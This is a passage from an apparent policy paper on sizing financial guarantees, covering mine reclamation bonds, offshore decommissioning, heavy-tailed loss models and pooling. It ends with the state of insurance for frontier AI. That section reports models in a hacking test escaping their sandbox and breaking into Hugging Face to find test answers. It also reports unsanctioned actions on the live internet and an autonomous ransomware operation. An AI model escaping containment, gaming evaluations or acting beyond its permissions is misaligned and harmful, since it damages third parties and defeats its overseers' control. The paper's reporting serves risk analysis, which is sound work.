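| **Direct cost** | **$600,000** |
| Direct cost after 10% inflation | $660,000 |
| Mobilisation, 5% | $33,000 |
| Contingency, 4% | $26,400 |
| Engineering redesign, 5% | $33,000 |
| Project management, 6% | $39,600 |
| Contractor's overhead, 15% | $99,000 |
| Contractor's profit, 7% | $46,200 |
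| **Required amount** | **$937,200** |

The bond is 56% more than the direct cost at today's prices, so a regulator that counted only direct costs, such as bulldozers and seed, would require far too little.

If the engineers have underestimated the earthmoving by a fifth, the correct bond would have been $1,077,780, and the regulator would be about $140,000 short. The contingency allowance would cover less than a fifth of that gap, but the bond would still pay for 87% of the work.

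The operator gets the bond back in stages. Once the operator has filled and graded the pit, the regulator may release up to 60%, or $562,320 in this example, if the rest would cover the remaining work. An operator can also lower its bond from the start by planning to keep less land open at once. The bond therefore gives the operator a direct financial reason to restore the land promptly. None of the accident-based amounts gives operators as direct a financial reason to improve safety.

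### Hardrock mines on federal land

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) applies a similar rule to gold, copper and other hardrock mines on the land it manages. Under Part 3809 of title 43 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator's financial guarantee must cover what it would cost the bureau to have a contractor carry out the restoration plan.

The hardrock rule covers more costs than the coal handbook. The guarantee must include the cost of building and running any water treatment plant the site needs, and of keeping the site stable while the government arranges contracts. If treatment must continue long after mining ends, the bureau can also make the operator set up a trust fund to pay for it. The rule is also stricter about the form of security. Since January 2001 the bureau has accepted no new corporate guarantees, which are backed only by a company's own promise to pay.

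### Why the estimate can be accurate

A restoration plan, written before mining begins, describes the work in detail, including the depth of topsoil. Contractors do similar work on roads and building sites, so it has market prices. Telesto Solutions (2010), an engineering firm, estimated costs at the Tyrone copper mine in New Mexico using a local supplier's quote for diesel, a reclamation company's quote for replanting, and a bid for crushed rock. It added 39.6% for indirect costs, close to the handbook's average, although its contingency allowance was only 2%.

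The bond only has to match the cost of the work, so the regulator also does not need a probability threshold like the FAA's for rocket launches. The remaining errors are mostly in volumes and prices, which an inspector can check and correct while the mine is still operating.

This accuracy takes expert labour. According to the handbook, two engineers using the same traditional method can arrive at different earthmoving volumes, especially in steep terrain such as Appalachia. The regulator has to review each mine's plan separately, and again midway through the permit term, at renewal and whenever the plan changes.

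Conditions at a failed mine can also be worse than the handbook's worst case, which assumes that the operator follows the approved plan and restores land as mining proceeds until the company fails. A company running out of money is likely to put off restoration, because filling in old pits earns nothing, and so it may leave more unrestored land than the plan allowed.

### Polluted water

The method works much less well when a mine pollutes water. Rock that contains sulphides can produce acid when exposed to air and water, and the acid can carry metals into streams for centuries. Unlike moving earth, treating this water may have to continue indefinitely.

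The coal handbook leaves the cost of treating acid drainage out of the first estimate unless the mine's permit anticipates the drainage. If drainage appears later, the regulator must raise the bond to cover all future treatment. By then the coal may be running out, and the operator may be unable to find a surety willing to guarantee a much larger sum.

The amount also becomes sensitive to financial assumptions. If treatment costs c a year for ever and a fund earns a return of r above inflation, the fund needs

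c ÷ r.

Suppose water from the hypothetical mine needs treatment indefinitely, at $100,000 a year. If the fund earns 3% a year, it needs $3.3 million, more than three times the original bond. If it earns 1%, it needs $10 million. Engineers may therefore know the yearly cost quite well and still be unable to give a reliable total.

Summitville, a gold mine in southern Colorado, is the best-known failure of a mining bond. The mine sprayed cyanide solution over heaps of crushed ore to dissolve the gold. The solution leaked, and the exposed rock produced acid. The owner went bankrupt in December 1992, leaving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop contaminated water from overflowing into the Alamosa River. The state held a bond of roughly $5 million, about 3% of the more than $150 million that the clean-up has cost the public.

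The Summitville bond failed mainly because it covered only the ordinary restoration of a mine that worked as planned, which Summitville did not. Today's hardrock rule is an improvement because it would require security for treatment that the bureau foresees. But it does not solve the problem of a mine whose water turns acidic after experts predicted that it would not.

### Estimates that go out of date

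Even a good estimate becomes outdated. Projecting the last five years of inflation forward works only if prices keep rising at the same pace, and construction costs rose much faster after 2020 than in the years used for the handbook's sample figure. Mines also expand, and a bond based on the size of last year's pit won't cover the cost of filling a larger one.

In 2008 GAO reviewed the bureau's figures for 1,463 hardrock operations, which together had about $982 million of financial assurance. The bureau reported that 52 of them had too little, by about $28 million in total. GAO put the shortfall at $61 million. The bureau had subtracted surpluses at some mines from shortfalls at others, although the government cannot use one company's bond to restore another company's mine.

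Even by GAO's figure, the shortfall was only about 6% of the total security. But this compares what operators had posted with what the bureau asked for based on the cost estimates, so it doesn't show whether the bureau had asked for enough.

### Self-bonds

A correct amount can also fail because of the form of security. Coal law lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay. OSMRE's first proposed rule for self-bonds, in 1978, required a net worth of at least twice the company's total bond obligations. The current rule is tighter. It limits self-bonds to a quarter of a company's tangible net worth in the United States and requires the company to have either a high credit rating or satisfactory ratios of assets to debts.

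These tests rely on a company's recent accounts, but a coal company's finances can deteriorate quickly. Three of the largest American coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. According to GAO, they had about $2 billion in self-bonds at the time. The same fall in demand for coal had hurt all three, so spreading self-bonds among them did little to reduce a regulator's risk.

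Wyoming held $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds. It settled for a priority claim on $61 million, about 15% of the estimated cost, if the company abandoned its mines. The companies kept most of their mines running and later replaced the self-bonds with outside security. Taxpayers avoided the full loss only because the mines were still worth operating. If coal prices had fallen further, the states would have had almost no security to pay for reclamation, even though they had estimated its cost correctly.

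In August 2016, OSMRE issued a policy advisory urging states to be more cautious about self-bonding, but it withdrew the advisory the following year. *Reclamation Performance Bonds*, a federal guide to the rules, notes that a few states refuse self-bonds altogether. In 2018, GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding. It found that regulators held about $10.2 billion in coal bonds, of which self-bonds still made up roughly 12%.

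### Bond pools

Some states require less than the full estimated cost from each operator and rely on a shared fund for the rest. West Virginia limits the bond for each mine to $5,000 an acre and taxes coal production to finance its fund. At that rate, the handbook's 20-acre underground site would need a bond of at most $100,000, about 8% of the handbook's figure. If the operator failed, the fund would have to cover the other $1.1 million.

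A pool makes sense if failures are few and unrelated. It is cheaper than making every operator secure the full cost, and it resembles the retrospective premiums that reactor owners owe. But the tax brings in less as mines close, and a slump in coal closes mines and bankrupts operators at the same time. In 2020, ERP Environmental Fund, which held more than 100 West Virginia mining permits, ran out of money. The state's environmental regulator told a court that taking over all of them could overwhelm the state's pool.

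In 2021, the environmental group Appalachian Voices estimated that restoring modern coal mines in seven eastern states would cost between $7.5 billion and $9.8 billion, and counted about $3.8 billion in bonds. The group campaigns for stronger rules, and its comparison overstates the likely public cost because solvent operators will do much of the work themselves. Even so, the gap would not be that large if each bond matched its mine's full cost. It exists largely because states choose not to require the full estimate, rather than because engineers get the estimate wrong.

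### Pollution that may never happen

In January 2017 the EPA proposed a rule under section 108(b) of the Superfund law, the federal law on cleaning up contaminated sites. Owners of hardrock mines and processing plants would have had to provide security for the estimated cost of dealing with possible future releases of hazardous substances, in addition to any reclamation bond for restoring the land.

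The EPA proposed a formula based on engineering estimates of the cost of cleaning up particular features of mines, such as open pits, waste heaps and ponds. The agency fitted equations that related each cost to the feature's size. An owner would enter its mine's measurements, add up the resulting costs, and then add 13.4% for damage to natural resources and a flat $550,000 for studying the effects on public health. Owners could reduce the amount by showing they already had suitable controls in place.

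The formula could estimate the cost of a clean-up, but not whether one would be needed. This limitation does not matter for a reclamation bond, because the work is practically certain to be required. A release may be unlikely, however, so requiring an owner to secure the full clean-up cost may tie up a large sum against a small risk.

The EPA estimated that the rule would require about $7.1 billion of security and cost the industry between $111 million and $171 million a year. It expected the rule to save the government only about $15 million a year in clean-up costs, roughly 0.2% of the security.

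In December 2017, under a new administration, the EPA decided not to adopt the rule. It argued that modern mining practices and existing federal and state programmes had already reduced the risk that taxpayers would have to pay. Environmental groups sued, and in July 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision. The court accepted that the statute let the EPA consider the financial risk to taxpayers, rather than every risk to health and the environment, and found the EPA's economic reasoning adequate.

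The $15 million estimate may be too low. Mines can pollute long after they close, so there had been little time to find out whether the modern mines that the EPA considered safe really were. The estimate also counts only the government's savings, and leaves out any harm that owners would have prevented because insurers were watching them. But even if the true figure were five times as high, it would still be less than the lowest estimate of what the rule would cost the industry. The ruling left the EPA free to conclude that an amount sized to the full clean-up was out of proportion to the risk. It did not decide whether cost formulas for pollution are accurate.

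### Percentiles for offshore platforms

Offshore oil companies must plug their wells and remove their platforms when production ends, which the industry calls decommissioning. As with a mine, this work is certain to be needed, but its cost varies between structures, and regulators now publish a range instead of a single figure.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which oversees the work, makes the estimates from the actual costs that companies have to report to it. Until 2020 it produced a single figure for each facility in the Gulf. It now gives three, as BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) explains. The P50 estimate has a 50% chance of covering the full cost, the P70 estimate a 70% chance and the P90 estimate a 90% chance. If C is the eventual cost, the P70 amount is the sum A for which

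P(C ≤ A) = 0.7.

A P70 estimate makes the accepted chance of a shortfall as explicit as the FAA's threshold for rockets does. It is also much easier to check, because actual costs should exceed the estimate at about three facilities in ten, and a regulator can count how many do.

BOEM adopted the P70 standard in *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024) and defended it as a balance between protecting taxpayers and encouraging production. Companies would have had three years to build up the security. BOEM conceded that some weak companies might go bankrupt under a P70 requirement, but pointed out that they might also go bankrupt at P50.

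The choice of percentile makes a fairly modest difference. Decommissioning everything now on the federal shelf would cost about $35 billion on the P50 estimates and $41 billion, or 17% more, on the P70 estimates. Consider a facility with a P50 cost of $10 million and a P70 cost of $11.7 million. If the logarithm of its cost follows a bell curve, the average shortfall after a default is about $1.5 million with P50 security and $0.8 million with P70 security. The extra $1.7 million of security cuts the average shortfall almost in half, but either amount of security would pay for most of the work.

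### Who has to provide the security

Which companies the rule exempts matters far more. In 2015 GAO found that the government held security for less than 8% of an estimated $38.2 billion in decommissioning liabilities, mainly because regulators had waived the requirement for companies that seemed financially strong. More than 30 offshore companies have gone bankrupt since 2009. ATP Oil & Gas still had a waiver when it filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Energy XXI and Stone Energy had obtained waivers less than a year before they filed.

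The 2024 rule exempts a company only if it or a co-owner has an investment-grade credit rating, or if the oil and gas still in the ground is worth at least three times the cost of decommissioning. BOEM expected the rule to produce $6.9 billion in new security. *Interior Department Moves to Cut Red Tape* (2026) says that small businesses would have had to provide about $6 billion of this.

In March 2026 the department proposed to reverse much of the rule. The proposal would lower the standard from P70 to P50, which would reduce each demand by about 15%. It would also accept a credit rating three steps lower, and exempt a company if any earlier owner of the lease has that rating and is liable for the same work. The department expects the changes to save the industry about $484 million a year. Most of the saving must come from the exemptions, because lowering the percentile could not save that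 much.

The case for counting earlier owners is that they stay liable for structures that existed when they sold. IPAA's *Coalition Offshore Financial Assurance Comment Letter* (2026), from a group of oil industry associations, argues that this liability has protected taxpayers from almost all decommissioning costs, and that the 2024 rule ignored it. BOEM adds that security from the current owner mainly protects the earlier owners, who can demand their own guarantees when they sell.

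The argument is reasonable for old platforms that a large oil company once owned. It does not apply to a structure that has had only one owner, and BOEM reports that losses from such properties have risen recently. The proposal would still allow regulators to demand security for work that no earlier owner is liable for. However, an earlier owner with a speculative-grade rating today could fail before the platform is removed. BOEM also warned in 2024 that the government's low losses so far are a poor guide to future losses, because companies have removed few of the major facilities.

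The argument for P50 is weaker. BOEM notes that many small companies consider P50 closest to their own estimates, but they make those estimates for their accounts, where a fair central figure is appropriate. A bond set at that figure would be too small half the time, and a surplus on one platform does not pay for a shortfall on another owner's platform.

When the department made its proposal, BOEM had not yet demanded the security that the 2024 rule requires, so neither standard had taken effect in practice. Several states and industry groups had sued to block the 2024 rule, and a court paused the case in April 2025. The comment period on the replacement closed on May 15, 2026, according to BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that the department merged its two offshore bureaus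 in July. The combined agency, the Marine Minerals Administration (Smith, 2026, *Critical minerals management on the federal seabed*), has not yet issued a final rule.

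## What heavy-tailed losses do to each method

The cost of removing an offshore platform varies so little that a bond with a 70% chance of covering it is only 17% larger than one with a 50% chance. Accident losses can vary much more, so raising the chance of coverage slightly can multiply the required amount many times over. A few dozen past accidents may be too few to estimate that increase.

### The Pareto model

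The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. If every accident costs at least m, the exceedance probability is

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a.

A lower value of a, the tail index, means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is 100 times rarer when a is 2, but only about six times rarer when a is 0.8. One accident in N causes a loss greater than m × N^(1/a).

| Tail index | Loss that one accident in 1,000 exceeds | Chance that an accident costs more than 100m | Share of expected loss left uncovered by cover of 100m |
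|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32m | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1.2 | 316m | 1 in 250 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 5,600m | 1 in 40 | No meaningful figure |

The last column compares areas under the exceedance curve. When a is above 1, the average loss is am/(a − 1), and a required amount of A leaves this share of it uncovered:

(1/a) × (m/A)^(a−1).

If m is $1 million and the required amount is $100 million, half of one percent of the expected harm is uncovered when the tail index is 2. When the index is 1.2, a third is uncovered, and doubling the cover to $200 million would still leave 29% uncovered. Reducing the uncovered share to 5% would require about $1.3 trillion of cover.

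When a is 1 or less, the average loss in the model is infinite. Each accident still has a finite cost, but the average of past losses never converges, because occasionally a new accident outweighs most of the earlier losses. No finite amount of cover can then pay a meaningful share of the expected loss.

### Estimates for real hazards

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published tail indices, many of which are below 1. The indices are 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. The paper gives no index for oil spills, but the nearest category is a French insurer's marine losses, at about 0.9. Chen and Wang chose their examples to show that infinite averages matter, so the list doesn't indicate how common such tails are.

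Truck crashes are near the borderline. In the insurers' records from 2013, claims above $500,000 were 1.9 times as common as claims above $1 million, which were 2.4 times as common as claims above $2 million. These ratios correspond to a tail index that rises from about 0.9 to 1.2, which helps explain why the few claims above the legal minimum account for so much of the money.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 reactor accidents since 1946. It counts damage to the plant itself as well as harm to others, and values each death at $6 million. The 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million have an estimated tail index of about 0.55. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174.

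Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) give the newest cyber estimate in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit several organisations. Because insurance records do not show the full economic loss, they measured each event by its number of victims, which gave a tail index of 0.74. They then extrapolated from the largest event, the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, assigning it a loss of $2 billion.

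| Size of event | Loss | Average wait | Standard deviation of the wait | Loss per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | $0.5 billion |
| 10 times MOVEit | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years | $0.7 billion |
| 100 times MOVEit | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years | $1.0 billion |
| 1,000 times MOVEit | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years | $2.2 billion |

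The last column divides the loss by the average wait. Larger, rarer events add more to the cost of an average year, as expected with an index below 1.

Henderson and colleagues conclude that cyber risk is insurable, because a $200 billion loss every two centuries or so would be no worse than natural disasters of the past 20 years. That is reasonable for a loss of that size, but larger losses matter even more on their own fitted curve, so the conclusion depends on the largest loss considered.

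### Measuring a tail from a short record

A regulator who knew that the tail index was 1.2 could at least calculate how much harm a given required amount would leave uncovered. An insurer with the same knowledge could set a price and add a margin for bad luck. Both are much worse off if the tail is heavy and they do not know how heavy.

The standard way to estimate the index, the Hill method, uses only the largest losses on record. The analyst takes the k largest, divides each by the smallest of them, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The estimate is one divided by that average, and its standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k. If 20 large accidents give an estimate of 1.2, the standard error is about 0.27, and the 95% range runs from 0.67 to 1.73. Because that range includes values both above and below 1, 20 accidents are too few to tell whether the average loss is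 finite. Narrowing the range to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take more than 550 large accidents.

Even banks, which have far more data than nuclear regulators, run into this problem. Chen and Wang describe a study of losses from fraud, errors and system failures in eight lines of banking business. Six of the eight estimates were below 1, but only two were significantly below it.

Different methods can also give different estimates for the same accidents. In a Pareto model with an index a below 1, the largest loss makes up about 1 − a of the total. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) uses this relationship to derive an index of 0.4 for reactor accidents from Fukushima's 60% share of total losses, whereas Wheatley and colleagues fitted an index of 0.55. The loss that one accident in 1,000 exceeds is about 285,000 times the minimum loss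 with an index of 0.55, and about 32 million times the minimum with 0.4.

The curve may also change shape beyond the largest recorded loss. Wheatley and colleagues found that the four largest radiation releases were well above the line that fits the smaller ones, which suggests that an accident can escalate out of control once it passes a certain point. They found weaker evidence of a similar jump in the cost of accidents. For earthquakes, *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* concluded that several curves fit equally well because there are so few extreme observations. Similarly, a lognormal curve, whose tail eventually becomes thinner, fits the cyber data at least as well as a Pareto curve.

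### Probability thresholds

A strict legal threshold magnifies these errors. Suppose that one operation in 1,000 causes an accident costing at least $1 million, and that 20 past accidents give the estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.67 to 1.73. Suppose also that the law sets the required amount at the loss that each operation has a one in ten million chance of exceeding, the threshold used to calculate the maximum probable loss for rocket launches. One in 10,000 of these accidents would exceed that amount.

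| Tail index | Amount at 1 in 100,000 | Amount at 1 in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | $14 million | $205 million |
| 1.2 | $46 million | $2.2 billion |
| 0.67 | $970 million | $930 billion |

The accident record is consistent with every row of the table. At the stricter threshold, the highest figure is about 4,500 times the lowest, so the choice of statistical method would in effect set the amount. At the looser threshold, the highest figure is still about 70 times the lowest.

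A longer record without a disaster would be only weak evidence for the lighter tail. Among 20 accidents, the chance that none costs more than $100 million is 92% if the tail index is 1.2 and 60% if it is 0.8.

A strict threshold suits rocket launches better, because the number of people under the flight path limits the harm. For an activity without such a physical limit, a regulator would have to choose where to end the loss curve.

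### Size proxies and cost estimates

A rate fitted to past losses has a similar problem, because it depends on whether the record happens to include a disaster. If a regulator had set an amount per reactor from the average damage in past accidents, adding Fukushima to the record would have multiplied that average by about two and a half. Another accident of that size could do the same, while a few decades without one would make the rate look too high.

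The proxy may still rank hazards reasonably well. In the cyber data, the four most costly events were all among the top ten by number of victims, although the attack on the software supplier CDK Global ranked only seventh. A ship's tonnage limits how much oil it can spill, but not the cost of each gallon spilled.

Estimates of restoration costs would be much less reliable if those costs had a heavy tail. With a tail index of 0.8, the amount with a 70% chance of covering the cost would be almost twice the amount with a 50% chance, instead of 17% more. The average shortfall would still be infinite. Chen and Wang cite evidence that cost overruns in information technology projects can have tails this heavy, so a plan for the work does not guarantee a predictable cost.

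Treating a mine's polluted water for ever can also produce a heavy tail, because the fund required depends on the return it earns. If the return after inflation is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 3%, the fund required for the mine whose treatment costs $100,000 a year follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $3.3 million and a tail index of exactly 1. Its average is therefore infinite, even though the engineers know the yearly cost precisely. Real uncertainty about returns is less extreme.

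### Cover that stops at a fixed sum

A rule based on the insurance available has the advantage of not needing a tail index. The fair price of limited cover depends much less on the tail than a probability threshold does. In the example with 20 past accidents, the average payment under a $100 million policy is $2.3 million per accident if the index is 1.73 and $11.8 million if it is 0.67. An insurer could allow for that fivefold uncertainty in its premium, but it could not sensibly price unlimited cover. *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) notes that full cover may be impossible when the expected loss is infinite.

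The limit protects the insurer by leaving losses above it to someone else. Wheatley and colleagues observe that only the state can be the insurer of last resort for extreme catastrophes. With their estimate of 0.55 for the tail exponent, about 17% of reactor accidents that cost more than $20 million would cost more than $500 million, the American primary layer, and about 2.5% would cost more than the $16.3 billion liability limit. These comparisons are rough because the accidents come from reactors around the world and the costs include damage to the plant, which liability insurance does not pay.

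### When pooling stops helping

Pooling normally makes losses more manageable, but it can do the opposite when losses have a heavy enough tail. If ten firms each agree to pay a tenth of one another's losses, each normally exchanges a small chance of a very large bill for a larger chance of a moderate one. With a heavy enough tail, each firm's chance of a very large bill rises too.

In a pool of n firms, a member pays only 1/n of each loss but shares in n times as many accidents. When tails are heavy, a very large total usually comes from one huge loss. If each firm has one independent Pareto loss, the chance that a member's bill exceeds a large sum x is therefore about

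n × (m/(nx))^a = n^(1−a) × (m/x)^a.

The term (m/x)^a is the chance that a firm on its own faces a very large bill, and joining the pool multiplies that chance by n^(1−a). In a pool of 95 members, the number of reactors in the retrospective premium scheme, pooling makes such a bill 95 times less likely if the tail index is 2, and 2.5 times less likely if it is 1.2. If the index is 0.8, pooling makes the bill 2.5 times more likely.

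*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves a stronger result for independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean. The average of several such losses is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given amount. Anyone who prefers smaller losses would therefore rather bear one whole risk than equal shares of several. Economists have known of related cases since 1965, according to *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026).

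Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, use this effect to explain why insurers may refuse to sell catastrophe cover, or to share it through reinsurance, even when the market has enough capital to spread the risk fully. This trap arises when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability. Sharing risks among many insurers would help them all, but no insurer wants to start because sharing among only a few can leave each worse off. They suggest that a central agency could coordinate the insurers.

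Congress solved a similar coordination problem by making every owner of a large reactor join the retrospective scheme. It also capped each owner's payment, so no owner faces the unlimited bill that makes pooling harmful in the model. Losses beyond those caps fall on victims or on Congress instead.

Pools for natural disasters also show that heavy-tailed losses can be shared. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (2025) cites funds for Florida hurricanes, Caribbean disasters and African disasters. Pools generally combine distant regions or different perils, so many members are less likely to suffer losses at once. The paper's analysis assumes that members' losses are independent. A pool whose members all use the same faulty component would gain much less from sharing losses, whatever the tail index.

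### The ceiling on real losses

Chen and Wang defend using models with infinite averages, even though real losses are limited by what exists to be destroyed and so have finite averages. They accept that the financial world is finite, but argue that these models often fit the data better and that cutting off the tail at a chosen point can give misleading answers.

The share of expected harm that the cover pays depends heavily on the assumed maximum loss. With a tail index of 0.8, a minimum loss of $1 million and cover of $100 million, a maximum of $10 billion gives an average loss of about $27 million, and the cover pays 31% of the expected harm. If the maximum is $1 trillion, the average is about $75 million and the cover pays 11%. Accidents costing millions of dollars would look the same in both cases, so records of them would not help in choosing between the two maximums.

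Wheatley and colleagues do this calculation for the world's reactors. If Fukushima is about the worst that can happen, the average yearly loss is about $1.5 billion. If the worst possible accident would cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the average yearly loss is about $5.5 billion. They see no sign in the record that losses have reached a ceiling, and suggest an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

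People's reactions may reduce the maximum loss from a cyberattack. As the NotPetya malware spread, companies it had not yet reached shut down their computers by hand. Henderson and colleagues have not included such responses in their model, and they think their extrapolation could be too pessimistic as a result.

A ceiling on losses does more to restore the benefit of pooling. Ibragimov and Walden (2007) show in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that pooling bounded losses can still raise the chance of exceeding a given sum, but only if the range of losses is wide enough. For two risks with a tail index of 0.85, their result guarantees this increase when the worst possible loss is about 2,700 times the loss that each risk has a 1% chance of exceeding. For 35 risks, the multiple is about 24,700. If the 1% loss were $1 billion, the guarantee would require a worst case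 of about $2.7 trillion for two risks and $24.7 trillion for 35.

On these figures, a ceiling would make pooling worthwhile for many large groups of firms. Ibragimov and Walden caution that their bounds are rough, so pooling may fail with much lower ceilings, and that it is more likely to fail if losses tend to occur together.

They also show that someone for whom each extra dollar of loss hurts more than the last would still choose to share bounded risks equally. A company with limited liability may instead prefer one concentrated risk, because it is equally bankrupt after losing $10 billion or $100 billion. Insurers can therefore have the same problem as the judgment-proof firms they insure, since neither bears the part of a loss that exceeds its assets.

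### What a limited amount still achieves

A required amount too small to cover the largest losses can still pay for most accidents in full. Even with a tail index of 0.8, cover of 100 times the minimum loss pays the full cost of 39 accidents in 40 and pays its full limit toward the other one.

Limited cover also gives an insurer a reason to watch the firm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an article by an employee of a company that underwrites AI risks, includes risk-based premiums, monitoring, deductibles and safety conditions among the insurer's tools. An insurer can also refuse to cover a firm or fund research into safer methods. These efforts have to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages, which Trout expects to grow with the policy limit. He acknowledges that insurers sometimes settle for box-checking or underprice risks to win customers.

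If insurers reward care, the benefit of a higher required amount depends on how heavy the tail of the loss distribution is. The table gives the average payment per accident when the minimum loss is $1 million.

| Cover | Index of 2 | Index of 1.2 | Index of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.9 million | $2.8 million | $3.9 million |
| $100 million | $2.0 million | $4.0 million | $8.6 million |
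| $1 billion | $2.0 million | $4.7 million | $15.9 million |

An insurer saves these payments, on average, when a firm prevents an accident. With a tail index of 2, raising the cover from $10 million to $1 billion hardly changes the saving. With a heavier tail, at an index of 0.8, the saving quadruples, and a well-informed insurer could pass the gain on to the firm through a lower premium. Heavy tails therefore strengthen the case for a high required amount, even though no affordable amount would cover the worst losses.

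The incentive applies only up to the covered sum. Suppose a firm with few assets has $500 million of cover, and a precaution would reduce the cost of its worst accident from $10 billion to $2 billion. Neither the firm nor the insurer would save anything, because the policy pays $500 million in both cases. They would still gain from preventing the accident altogether.

Preventing ordinary accidents does not necessarily make extreme ones less severe. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median damage from reactor accidents costing more than $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail became much heavier. They suggest that the safety improvements after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing the largest ones, although better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the change. A regulator that wants firms to contain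 their worst accidents will probably have to require precautions directly.

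## Frontier AI: what is known about possible losses and available insurance

Regulators who set amounts for ships, reactors and mines could use decades of accident records or the market price of the work. The loss record for frontier AI goes back only a few years and contains no catastrophe, so almost all claims about the largest losses are judgements.

### Claims so far

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the main AI-related losses, claims and settlements. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars because of its chatbot. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

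The four sums vary widely, but the cases have little in common. Arup's loss came from fraud, and Anthropic's settlement came from a copyright dispute. CSIS nevertheless treats all four as the same failure, a system that confidently produces false content, and concludes that AI claims have no stable average size. Anthropic's settlement is the only one of the four sums that a frontier developer has agreed to pay, and it doesn't show what an accident would cost.

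Counts of AI lawsuits and incidents are easier to find than estimates of the resulting losses. By one tally, the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but a cumulative count can only rise, and this one started near zero. Stanford's AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024. Neither the lawsuit count nor the incident count measures how much anyone lost.

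A developer also would not owe compensation for every loss its models cause. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Other developers' terms are similar, though several of these developers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers. These limits don't apply to people outside the contract. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, the patients could sue the developer without any such limit, but they would have to prove that it was legally responsible.

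### Escapes from testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment, with their safeguards switched off. According to CSIS, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that contained them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. They were in its systems for about four days. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen defences, but this request is not a measure of the damage. In August, Meta disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models.

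The UK's AI Security Institute supplied a rarer kind of evidence, an incident rate. It reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. An insurer could use this rate to compare models but not to set a premium, because none of the incidents caused substantial harm, and a rate of misbehaviour in tests can't be converted into dollars without knowing how often such misbehaviour would lead to damage.

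### Estimates of a catastrophe

No insurer or researcher appears to have published a loss model for AI catastrophes comparable to the FAA's simulations of rocket launches. There also seems to be no public dollar estimate for a large AI-enabled cyberattack or a biological attack. The closest substitute is an estimate by Henderson and colleagues, based on ordinary cyber claims, that a $200 billion event occurs about once in 200 years. Those claims predate AI agents that can run an attack by themselves. CSIS reports that an autonomous agent carried out a ransomware operation in July 2026 after a human had chosen the target, so the estimated frequency may already be too low.

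The figure people cite for worst-case losses comes from a comparison with COVID-19. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours compulsory insurance for developers, points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and argues that an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more.

| Loss | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
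| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | Data: an agreed payment |
| Cyberattack 100 times the size of the MOVEit breach | $200 billion | Model: an extrapolation from ordinary cyber claims |
| AI-enabled catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 | $16 trillion | Judgement: a comparison with a pandemic |

The expected loss from a pandemic that AI helps cause depends on how likely one is, as well as on the $16 trillion COVID-19 figure. If the chance were one in 1,000 a year, the expected loss would be $16 billion a year, and if it were one in 100,000, $160 million a year. People who study the question disagree about the chance by at least a factor of 100. The $16 trillion is also not an estimate of liability, because many of a pandemic's costs, such as the income people lose by staying at home, would be hard to recover from a developer in court.

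Insurers have assessed the risk from AI but have not modelled it. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI and found that it failed three parts outright. One was the maximum possible loss, and another was insurers' ignorance of how customers use AI. CSIS gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. Either would be a serious gap, since premiums depend on both.

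The maximum loss is a problem for insurers because many companies use the same few models. A fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once, and spreading policies across industries would not protect an insurer because those policies could all be exposed to the same fault. CSIS says no insurer has yet put a credible price on this risk. A survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data, because insurers know little about how their customers use AI.

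### What the developers have

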